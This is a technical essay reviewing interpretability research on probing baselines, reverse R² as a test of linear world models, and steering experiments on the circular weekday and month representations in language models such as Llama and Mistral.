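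Grammar is harder to probe in an untrained model. In *Dive into the Chasm* (2024), a probe for parts of speech scored 6.8 on an untrained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and 48.6 on the trained one. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) suggests why. Its probes on untrained models did better than always guessing the most common label, but no better than probes on the embedding layer alone, and disturbing the surrounding words changed their accuracy by less than one point. The random layers passed on the word's identity and added almost nothing from its context. Sentiment often follows from single words, so the word's identity may be enough for a sentiment probe.

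The baseline also depends on what the researcher randomises. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, which may help explain why a probe on their "random" model still did so well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends several kinds of baseline, including resetting one block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint and applying a random rotation to the activations. A rotation doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, so it can only test claims about individual neurons. The paper reports that comparing probe results with those from randomised networks eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

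Untrained layers can be useful to a network. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) found that transformers with random internal layers could learn arithmetic and memorisation tasks when only their embeddings were trained. So when a probe does no better than its untrained baseline, the network may still use the information the probe finds, even though the result gives no evidence that training created it.

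### What counts as a linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger condition than decodability. Let z̃ be the factors after rescaling them to be uncorrelated with variance 1. An activation f(x) can always be written as

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where μ is the average activation and ε is whatever a linear function of the factors leaves over. The network is a linear world model with residual level σ² if the variance of ε is at most σ² times the variance of Wz̃. When σ² is 0.01, for example, the factors account for at least 99% of the activations' variance. The name suggests more than the definition requires, since it says nothing about prediction or planning.

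Reverse R² measures the factors' share directly:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E(f)‖²

with W and μ chosen to minimise the error. The idea comes from neuroscience. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, used it to compare image models with monkeys' brains. Predictions between two monkeys were about equally good in both directions, but predictions between models and monkeys were not, partly because the models had units with no counterpart among the recorded neurons.

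Suppose one coordinate of an activation equals a factor with variance 1, and the other coordinates are unrelated to it and have a total variance of 19. A probe can recover the factor exactly, so forward R² is 1. But the factor explains only 1/20 of the activation's total variance, so reverse R² is 0.05.

Whether 0.05 is low depends on how the remaining variance is spread. A linear function of r independent factors can vary in at most r directions, and no r directions hold more variance than the first r principal components. If the components have variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, reverse R² therefore can't exceed the ceiling

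C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

A second measure, spectral concentration, rescales each of the first r principal components to variance 1 and averages the share of their variance that is linear in the factors. The table shows both measures for two versions of the example.

| | Cloud A | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the factor's direction | 1 | 1 |
| Variances of the other directions | 38 of 0.5 | one of 10, 18 of 0.5 |
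| Forward R² | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse R² | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ceiling | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Share of the ceiling | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Spectral concentration | 1 | 0 |

In both clouds, 95% of the variance lies outside the factor's direction, so neither is close to a linear world model. The factor is the largest single source of variation in cloud A, but in cloud B another source is ten times larger. A PCA map would show the factor on the first axis in A and on the second in B.

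The third diagnostic is transfer. The researcher trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another where the same factors vary but the inputs look different. A probe that relied on details specific to the first condition should fail.

### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measures on a small simulation. They passed two factors, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, through 256 fixed random waves and then through a ReLU network, with widths ranging from 4 to 1,024. They either left the network untrained or trained it to output the factors. The untrained network's forward R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100, so an ordinary probe could barely be used to distinguish wider untrained networks from trained ones. At a width of 1,024, the results were as follows.

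| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the first two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 25% |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. The team argues that the final readout needs large weights to recover a factor from a low-variance direction, so the penalty favours putting the factors in high-variance directions. This is plausible, but the penalty applied to every layer, so it could also have worked by shrinking activity that the task didn't need. Penalising only the readout would separate the two effects.

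The trained networks were still nonlinear. Across 2,000 test points, the network trained with weight decay used 1,988 different patterns of active and inactive units on average, whereas a linear network would use one.

As the untrained network widened, its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2 instead of falling to zero. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to finite width. The input is a likelier cause, because a linear function of the two factors already explained 25% of the variance of the 256 waves. New random units sample the same mixture as the existing ones, so there is little reason to expect the factors' share of the variance to keep falling.

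The other two measures were less able to distinguish trained from untrained networks when the networks were wide. Spectral concentration in untrained networks rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, compared with almost 1 in trained networks. In the transfer test, probes were trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on points farther out. At large widths, they did almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones.

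### Cartoon scenes in two styles

SVG-World, the team's main benchmark, consists of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. The same 10,000 layouts appear in an underwater style and a Western style. The team tested 12 factors, which are the position coordinates of the people and animals. The program that generated the scenes also varied skin colour and the direction each person faced, so some of the variance that positions don't explain comes from known factors that the team left out.

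The first test used DINOv3-B/16, an image transformer trained on photographs without labels. With the same fixed penalty on both probes' weights, forward R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. This comparison exaggerated what training added, because the untrained network's features had 14 to 29 times less variance, which made the penalty much harsher for them. Tuning the penalty separately for each network raised forward R² to 0.66 for the untrained network and 0.91 for the trained one.

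Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one, and tuning the penalty hardly changed it. The next table uses the tuned penalty and averages results over the two styles. The summary vector is a vector the transformer computes for the whole image, and the patch average is the mean of the transformer's vectors for small squares of the image.

| Features | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
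|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, summary vector | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Trained, patch average | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Untrained, summary vector | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Raw pixels, 32 × 32 | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training creates structure well beyond random features but far short of a linear world model. This conclusion calls for some caution because positions explain about as much of the variance of the raw pixels (the control in the last row) as of the trained network's summary vector, and a larger share of the ceiling. The untrained network loses most of this structure, so the tenfold gap between the trained and untrained networks is partly due to the low baseline. Only the patch average clearly improves on the pixels.

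Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the trained summary vector and 0.03 for the untrained one. Capturing 90% of the variance that positions could predict took the first 17 principal components in the trained network and the first 55 to 59 in untrained versions.

To test transfer, the team trained probes on one style and tested them on the other. They measured correlation because the features had different scales in the two styles. With patch averages and the fixed penalty, the trained network's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the untrained network's fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the gap between them stayed at about 0.4. Raw pixels seem unlikely to transfer as well, which makes this better evidence of learned structure than reverse R², but the team doesn't report a transfer result for raw pixels.

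The transfer result doesn't hold for every architecture. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored 0.34 across styles, and its untrained version scored 0.31. For ResNet-50, the untrained version scored higher than the trained one, 0.46 against 0.27. Even for DINOv3, the transferred predictions from the summary vector explained only 16% and 31% of the variance in the two directions after rescaling.

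Reverse R² also shouldn't be used as a quality score. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Reverse R² may have fallen because the larger model represents more things besides position.

### Photographs and the choice of encoding

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is smiling. The labels explained 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling in trained DINOv3 and CLIP models, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 in untrained ones. Spectral concentration was 0.15 to 0.17 for the trained models and 0.02 to 0.03 for the untrained ones. This test extends the comparison to real photographs, but it lacks the main advantage of a drawing program, because 40 labels leave out much of what makes two photographs differ.

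On three standard benchmarks of simple rendered or photographed objects, the untrained network often had a higher reverse R² than the trained one. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, which shows a single object in a plain room, forward R² was 0.96 with or without training, while reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. A few factors, such as wall and floor colour, account for most of the pixel variance in these images, and reverse R² on the raw pixels was 0.84. An untrained network can therefore score highly because its activations stay close to its input.

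The sign of some of these comparisons also depended on how the team encoded the factors as numbers. The table shows the trained network's reverse R² minus the untrained network's under each encoding. The standard encoding represents a cyclic factor by its sine and cosine and leaves out categorical factors such as shape. The ordinal encoding numbers the values of every factor in order. The last encoding is the standard one plus a yes-or-no column for each category.

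| Benchmark | Network | Standard | Ordinal | With categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.29 |
| dSprites | CLIP | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | −0.56 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | −0.75 | −0.07 | −0.49 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | −0.21 | −0.34 | −0.48 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | +0.06 | −0.21 | −0.42 |

Reverse R² depends on how the researcher encodes the factor. If the activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a ring, the sine and cosine of each day's angle predict their positions exactly, and reverse R² is 1. If we instead number the days from 1 to 7, Monday to Sunday, the best linear prediction explains only 33% of the variance in the same activations, because it places Monday and Sunday at opposite ends of a line. A low reverse R² can therefore mean that the researcher encoded the factor badly, so a comparison between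 networks is only meaningful for a stated set of factors and a stated encoding.

### Whether a larger share means greater importance

Reverse R² measures how much of a cloud's variation a set of factors explains, which may differ greatly from how much the network relies on them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, even though the output depended equally on both.

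This has little effect on the network's performance because later weights can compensate. A direction with a tenth of the variance needs weights only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large to have the same effect. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so part of the difference also came from the order of learning. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found similar biases towards features more common in the data.

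Kutluozen and colleagues accept much of this. They say that low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors but not other kinds of structure. They also say that their measures understate factors in sparse, low-variance or superposed directions. A feature that adds a vector of length 1 to 1% of activations contributes a variance of only 0.0099, however decisive it is on those inputs. A factor that follows a curve also scores low unless the encoding matches the curve.

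The objection rules out reverse R² as a measure of importance, but reverse R² can still be used against the common overstatement that a network organises its inputs mainly by position. If that were true, position would explain much of the variance, and a reverse R² of 0.18 is good evidence that it does not. The low value is not evidence that the network fails to represent position or use it.

Variance itself can also matter, because noise of a fixed size does more damage to a low-variance direction. Lampinen and colleagues note that the size of the change needed to alter behaviour depends on how strongly the network represents a feature.

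### Reverse probes on language models

Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work, but *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) independently applies a similar regression to BERT and to wav2vec2, a speech model. Its "encoding probe" predicts activations from several sets of features at once, and Shen, Bentum and colleagues report the unexplained variance (1 − R²). They then refit the probe without one set, and the increase in unexplained variance is what that set contributes beyond all the others.

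Decoding scores for different properties have no common scale. In wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But the number of speakers differs from the number of sounds, and these scores don't show which property shapes the activations more.

Removing features one set at a time also helps separate the contributions of correlated properties. Suppose words and grammar together explain 20% of the variance, words alone explain 18%, and grammar alone explains 5%. Grammar then adds 2 points beyond words, and words add 15 beyond grammar. The remaining 3 points are shared, and the regression can't assign them to either. Shen and colleagues report that syntactic and lexical features each contributed independently, while the effects of speaker identity varied strongly with the model's training and the dataset.

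Their features are annotations of natural speech and text, so the list is incomplete, as it is for CelebA. Sentences built from templates are closer to images made by a drawing program, where all the factors are known. In the weekday sentences, every template appears with every day, so the variance of the activations splits exactly into a part due to the template, a part due to the day, and a part due to particular combinations of the two. With one yes-or-no column per day, reverse R² is the share of the variance due to the day. This figure would apply only to those twenty templates, but reporting it beside a probe's accuracy would take one line of code.

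### Networks whose shape theory predicts

Known factors can also test topological methods, if theory predicts what shape the activations should have. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained small networks on addition modulo 59, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. There are 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. Earlier work had found that a first-layer neuron computes approximately

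cos(2πfa/59 + φ) + cos(2πfb/59 + ψ)

before its nonlinearity, where f is a frequency and φ and ψ are offsets. The team proved that if φ equals ψ in every neuron of a group with the same f, the group's activations form a filled disc. If the two offsets are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Networks that add the representations of a and b, or combine them with attention, mostly learned nearly equal offsets, while networks that receive the two representations side by side did not. As predicted, persistent homology mostly found discs in the first layer of the networks that add or use attention, and tori in the first layer of the others. This is a good result for the method, although the prediction is based on fitted offsets rather than a shape the team imposed.

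PCA also distinguished the two shapes, but only through the explained variance. For the discs, two components explained more than 99% of the variance. For the torus, four components explained about 25% each. When the variances are equal, PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary, and some pairs of axes project a torus onto the same disc that the other networks learned. A two-dimensional map alone could therefore make the two shapes look identical.

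Persistent homology was less reliable at the output, where the activations should form a ring. It sometimes found a disc instead, and in every case the team checked by hand, the ring's hole was too small for the method to detect. As the scale grows, a small hole fills in early, and the method misses it if the points around its edge haven't connected by then. A long bar is therefore stronger evidence that a loop exists than a missing bar is that it doesn't.

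A similar problem may have affected a well-known account of how networks simplify data. In 2020, Naitzat and colleagues passed toy datasets with known loops and components through trained networks. When measured with persistent homology, most of these features appeared to vanish in the first few layers. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the analysis with a method that ignores distances and tracks which inputs a layer maps to the same point. With this method, the features disappeared more slowly in all three datasets. The early layers seem to have squeezed and twisted the shapes until the holes were hard to detect, well before the networks merged inputs on opposite sides of the holes.

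## Interventions: does the network use the shape?

Researchers test whether a network uses a shape by changing an activation during a forward pass and observing the effect on the output. The circle of weekdays is a good test case. A dictionary search found it without day labels, and its seven points give a long bar whether or not anything lies between them. Several teams have intervened on it, and their results at first seem to conflict.

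### Moving the day around the circle

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", combining each day with each number from one to seven. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On the equivalent 144 prompts about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. Neither model could do similar sums written as modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

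The intervention changes the day that the prompt names:

1. Take the activations at the day name in one layer and keep their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map P from these five coordinates to a circle, with day α at the angle 2πα/7.
3. To change the day to α′, move the activation to the point for α′ and replace everything else in it with the average over all the prompts.

In symbols, the new activation is

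h′ = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(α′) − PWh̄)

where h̄ is the average activation, the rows of W are the five components, c(α′) is the target point on the circle, and P⁺ (the pseudoinverse of P) turns a point on the circle back into five coordinates. The third step averages the rest of the activation because it may contain another copy of the day, which would pull the answer back.

The team measured how much this raised the logit (the score before softmax) of the new answer relative to the old one. In early layers, the intervention had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

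Two coordinates are therefore enough for the later layers to identify the day in the prompt. But this test uses only the seven points that the days already occupy, so a later layer could be using them as seven labels in a lookup table.

Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activation over a grid of 2,100 positions, from the circle's centre out to twice its radius, and recorded the answer with the highest logit at each one. The answer depended on the angle, and they conclude that the angle encodes the day. However, seven separate labels could produce the same pattern. If each day's score is the dot product of the position with a vector pointing towards that day, the day nearest in angle scores highest, and the plane divides into seven wedges of about 51 degrees. Because only the highest-scoring day was recorded, we can't tell whether the scores change gradually or suddenly at the borders.

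The plane from the dictionary search also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, where the team found it, its effect was slightly weaker than that of a circle fitted with day labels (average logit difference −2.01 against −2.58, where lower is stronger). When the team used both at layer 6 without refitting, the plane still had an effect (−2.32), but the fitted circle had none (0.03). The fitted circle had probably picked up details specific to its layer.

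### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested activations between the averages for the seven days of the week. They worked at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token before the model answers. For each pair of days, they moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps, either along their smooth curve through all seven averages or in a straight line, as ordinary steering does.

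Probability passed through the days in order along the curve, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the team compared them with the curve that the model's ordinary output probabilities form. The distance from a steered output p to a point q on that curve is

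d(p, q) = −log Σ √(p_i q_i)

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. They took the distance to the nearest point on the curve and added it up along each path.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage comes from the curve passing through the averages for the intermediate days. An activation close to Wednesday's average should make the model answer "Wednesday", so any path that visits the averages in calendar order should produce the days in order. Comparing the curve with a path of straight segments between neighbouring averages would show whether the smooth bends between the days matter.

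The jumps also suggest that dimensions outside the plane of the ring affect the answer. In a flat ring, a straight line from Tuesday to Friday still passes through the angles for Wednesday and Thursday, only closer to the centre. But the averages for the seven days can spread over as many as six dimensions. If all seven were equally far apart, the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday would be closer to those two than to any other day, and the output could jump.

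Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They took a path along the curve of ordinary outputs and used an optimiser to find activations that produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. This is better evidence, because the optimisation didn't target the activation curve. However, the search was limited to the first 32 principal components, and the target output path already went through the days in order.

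Their clearest example of a continuous concept comes from a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced blurred cars and then a sudden jump. The training frames show the car at intermediate positions, so the curve between any two averages corresponds to positions the network has seen. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and along the output curve. This correlation is weaker evidence here because they computed the "output" probabilities from the activation's distance to each position's average.

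### Seven steps around the ring

A smooth curve through the averages for the seven days might connect separate states with nothing meaningful in between, since there are no inputs in which today is 40% of the way from Monday to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the opposite view, that every point on the fitted curve corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept. They argue that smooth steering at layer 28 is weak evidence for this assumption, because a change so close to the output passes almost directly into the logits.

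They therefore steered at layer 2, at the day name, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. If a is the original activation, c is the average for the day in the sentence, and σ(u) is the point at position u on the fitted curve, the steered activation is

x = a + σ(u) − c

This keeps whatever else the activation contains. The experiment uses the twenty sentence templates instead of questions about weekday sums because such questions push the model to name a day, which alone might produce discrete behaviour. The seven day names get 74% of the next-token probability after those questions, but only 2% at the end of the template sentences.

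Equal moves around the ring barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days, so a plot of the total change looked like a staircase with seven steps. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it didn't arise only at the output. On the weekday sums that Wurgaft and colleagues used, steering at the day name in layer 2 also produced a staircase, while steering at the last token in layer 28 produced a smooth change. The two studies agree about the effect of steering at each place.

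Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity directly, using the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much a tiny change in each coordinate at layer 2 alters each coordinate at layer 28. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines all directions of change into one number. This norm was lowest at the seven days, and the low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

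The table shows how many times more sensitive the network was between days than at them, for positions on the ring.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

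The contrast is large for movement along the ring, which produces the staircase. For all directions combined, the map of spokes in Llama reflects a difference of 12%, and GPT-2 XL shows almost no difference. The evidence that the network reacts in steps to movement around the ring is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the days sit in generally calm regions.

One possible explanation is that the outputs include seven separate day names, whose logits change a lot during steering even when their probabilities are tiny. To test this, the team removed the 14 tokens for day names (each with and without a leading space) from the output, which weakened the pattern considerably but left seven peaks. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same peaks, and the tokens that followed the pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays. Day names therefore amplify the steps but don't fully explain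 them.

The fitted curve is also a weak point because it is only a guess between the averages, and high sensitivity there might mean that the true path runs elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues respond that anyone who steers along such a curve would have the same problem. That is a good answer about steering, but it leaves open whether the network has some other continuous path between the days.

They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify activations that real inputs produce. Earlier studies found that small changes to real activations often have little effect, but nobody has established why. Later layers may correct small errors. A network that has to identify which day a sentence mentions would benefit from ignoring small shifts around the ring, and it would then be using the ring as seven labels.

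### Looking for meaning between the days

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the representation is continuous. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, phrases like "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if position on the ring represented time.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times for each day. The shifts went in the expected directions but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If a full day corresponds to about 51 degrees, 6.3 degrees is only three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between clock times (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

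They then tested whether the model uses these small shifts. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they computed the model's predicted hour and steered the activation at the day name halfway towards a neighbouring day. If position on the ring represented time, this would move the activation by 12 hours. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

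A step of the same size in a different direction changed the prediction by 1.8 hours towards earlier times and 1.1 hours towards later ones. This direction was the average difference between activations for late and early times, with the component along the ring removed. A random direction had almost no effect. The comparison makes the negative result convincing because it shows that the same prompts and step size can reveal information about time when it is there.

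Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The team wrote 6,720 sentences that favour one of two days to varying degrees, from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to the reverse. As the days became equally likely, the activations moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre, but most still lay in one of two groups, each lined up with one of the named days. An average over both groups would fall between them, where few individual activations lie.

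Their measurement of the activations' angular distance from the nearest day is weak evidence of clustering by itself. The distance was 0.19 to 0.22 of the spacing between days and didn't grow with uncertainty, but points spread evenly around the ring would average 0.25. The two visible groups are better evidence, but they separated cleanly only for days two or three apart. The dispute is about the gaps between neighbouring days, where the groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

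In web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the team had subtracted what each context contributes to all seven days. The subtraction would not have removed any rotation of the ring between contexts, and the team found little rotation. But every excerpt ended in the name of a day, and other words may occupy at least one of the gaps, since the dictionary search in Mistral had found that words for the weekend lie between Saturday and Sunday. Even with one or two extra labels, the ring would still be far from a continuous scale of time.

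Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to weekdays, which are discrete to begin with. They leave continuous concepts, such as colour, to future work.

### Calendar sums that don't use the calendar circle

Llama-3.1-8B does calendar sums by ordinary addition, although its activations also arrange the days in a circle. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving parts of activations from one prompt to another.

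They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions that hold one chosen variable. If the columns of R are those directions, h_o is the activation from one prompt and h_c the activation from another, the method replaces h_o with

h′ = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

so that only the part within the chosen directions changes. It trains R until the model's answers change as they should if that part held the variable. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

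Swapping the starting value or the number to add at the last token, just before the second half of layer 18, gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the second half, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer began to work. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in the second half of layer 18, several layers before a circle of answers appears.

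The next experiment tests whether the model answers month questions by ordinary addition or by moving around a circle of twelve months. Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, so a circle would put them at the same point. When the team moved the layer-18 state from month questions into prompts of the form "a + b =", the two sums produced different numbers. The state from "Six months after August" made the model output 14. The model output the predicted total in over 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high, a pattern the team noticed), and it never output a month. Moving the state for "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer February.

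The transferred state also gave the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total (30 in this example) into a month.

Llama does use circles for this addition, but their periods don't match the calendar's. It represents a sum n as an angle 2πn/T for several periods T, including 2, 5 and 10. For n = 14, the point is back at the start of the period-2 circle, four fifths of the way round the period-5 circle and two fifths of the way round the period-10 circle. Combining the periods distinguishes numbers that fall on the same point of a single circle.

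Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Removing only the two neurons for odd and even sums made the model's predictions for months spread to neighbouring months.

These results fit the earlier interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the day named in the question and so changed one of the numbers in the sum. Those experiments did not establish how the model combines that day with the number of days to add. Feucht and colleagues studied a slightly different Llama model, and only questions that count forwards. They haven't yet worked out how the model turns 14 into February.

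### Addition that runs on the circle

According to Engels and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found circular representations in small transformers that were trained only on modular addition and had learned to generalise, and Nanda, Zhong and their colleagues later showed how the networks compute with these representations.

One method is known as the clock. Suppose the task is a + b modulo p, and the network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πf/p for some whole number f. It represents b in the same way. Two standard identities then give the position of the sum:

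cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network scores each candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. Sums above p need no separate conversion, because going all the way around the circle returns to the same point.

For seven days, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/7) ≈ 0.62, well below the correct answer's score of 1. Modulo 59, the best wrong answer scores 0.994, whatever f is. Using several values of f helps because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. Small periods seem to play a similar role in Llama's ordinary addition.

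These formulas calculate with the positions on the circle, so they would give wrong answers if we shuffled the numbers around it, but a lookup table would work with the seven days in any order.

A second method, called the pizza, starts from the same circles but adds the coordinates instead of multiplying them:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

The sines combine in the same way. The resulting point's angle depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre on a − b. Varying a − b moves the point towards or away from the centre, which also explains the filled discs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found with equal offsets. A researcher who sees circles for a and b therefore can't tell which method the network uses without examining the next step.

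The clock also suggests a sharper test for language models. Suppose an intervention moves the day half a step around its circle and the number to add half a step around its own. If the model adds angles, its answer should move by one full day, but there is no reason to expect this if it treats the positions as labels.

These small networks were trained to solve only one problem. A language model's training data contains far more ordinary addition than addition modulo 7, which may be why Llama reuses its general addition method for dates.

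### How word statistics produce circles

If Llama doesn't add months on the calendar circle, why does the circle exist at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words occur together. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability that they appear near each other, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors from the strength of association

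M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / P_iP_j)

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount changes little.

Four seasons are enough to show how a circle follows. Suppose the associations are:

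| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

We can assign the seasons the coordinates (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying the table by this list gives (4, 0, −4, 0), which is four times the original, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Once we centre the vectors, these two patterns account for all the variation. Plotting one against the other puts winter opposite summer and spring opposite autumn, with the seasons in order around the centre.

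For twelve months, the patterns are sines and cosines that complete one, two or more cycles a year. Association falls smoothly with distance in time, so the pair with one cycle a year has the largest eigenvalue, and the months form a circle in the first two principal components. The faster waves add ripples in other dimensions. Karkada and colleagues derived these shapes and found them both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside language models. The embedding models are trained only on which words occur together, not to answer questions about dates.

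The circle survived even when the team removed the associations between months. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the remaining associations were enough to put the months in order (the team left out "May" because it has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" follow the seasons, so each month's associations with them reveal its place in the year. The team ran this experiment only for months, so it doesn't show whether enough words follow a weekly rhythm to do the same for days.

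*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. The months formed a circle in the network's 1,000-dimensional space. They also formed a circle when the researchers applied PCA directly to the inputs.

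Their explanation is that overlap between directions can help. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the network assigns a higher probability to one when the other is present, which is usually right. Sharing directions also keeps the weights small. In an idealised case, projecting the words onto 1,000 shared dimensions requires a total squared weight of 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for giving every word its own direction of length one.

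However, the shape depends on the number of dimensions the network has as well as on the statistics. In a smaller test with twelve features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

For claims about what a network computes, word embeddings trained on the same text are a better baseline than a network with random weights. A random network hasn't learned which words occur together, so a circle that appears only after training could still reflect only word statistics.

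A network could still use a circle that comes from word statistics. Wurgaft and colleagues also studied shapes that training text can't supply directly. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with long random walks on it. The statistics of these walks led the model's activations to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving the activations along one direction of the sheet changed the model's predicted position in that direction and barely affected its position in the other.

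### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can put a network in a state it would never reach by itself. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 2), and x never exceeds 1 on real inputs, so the neuron always outputs 0. An experimenter who sets x to 5 gets an output of 3 and may wrongly conclude that the neuron matters. An experimenter may also wrongly dismiss a feature that the network normally uses, if later layers correct the strange activation and hide the feature's effect.

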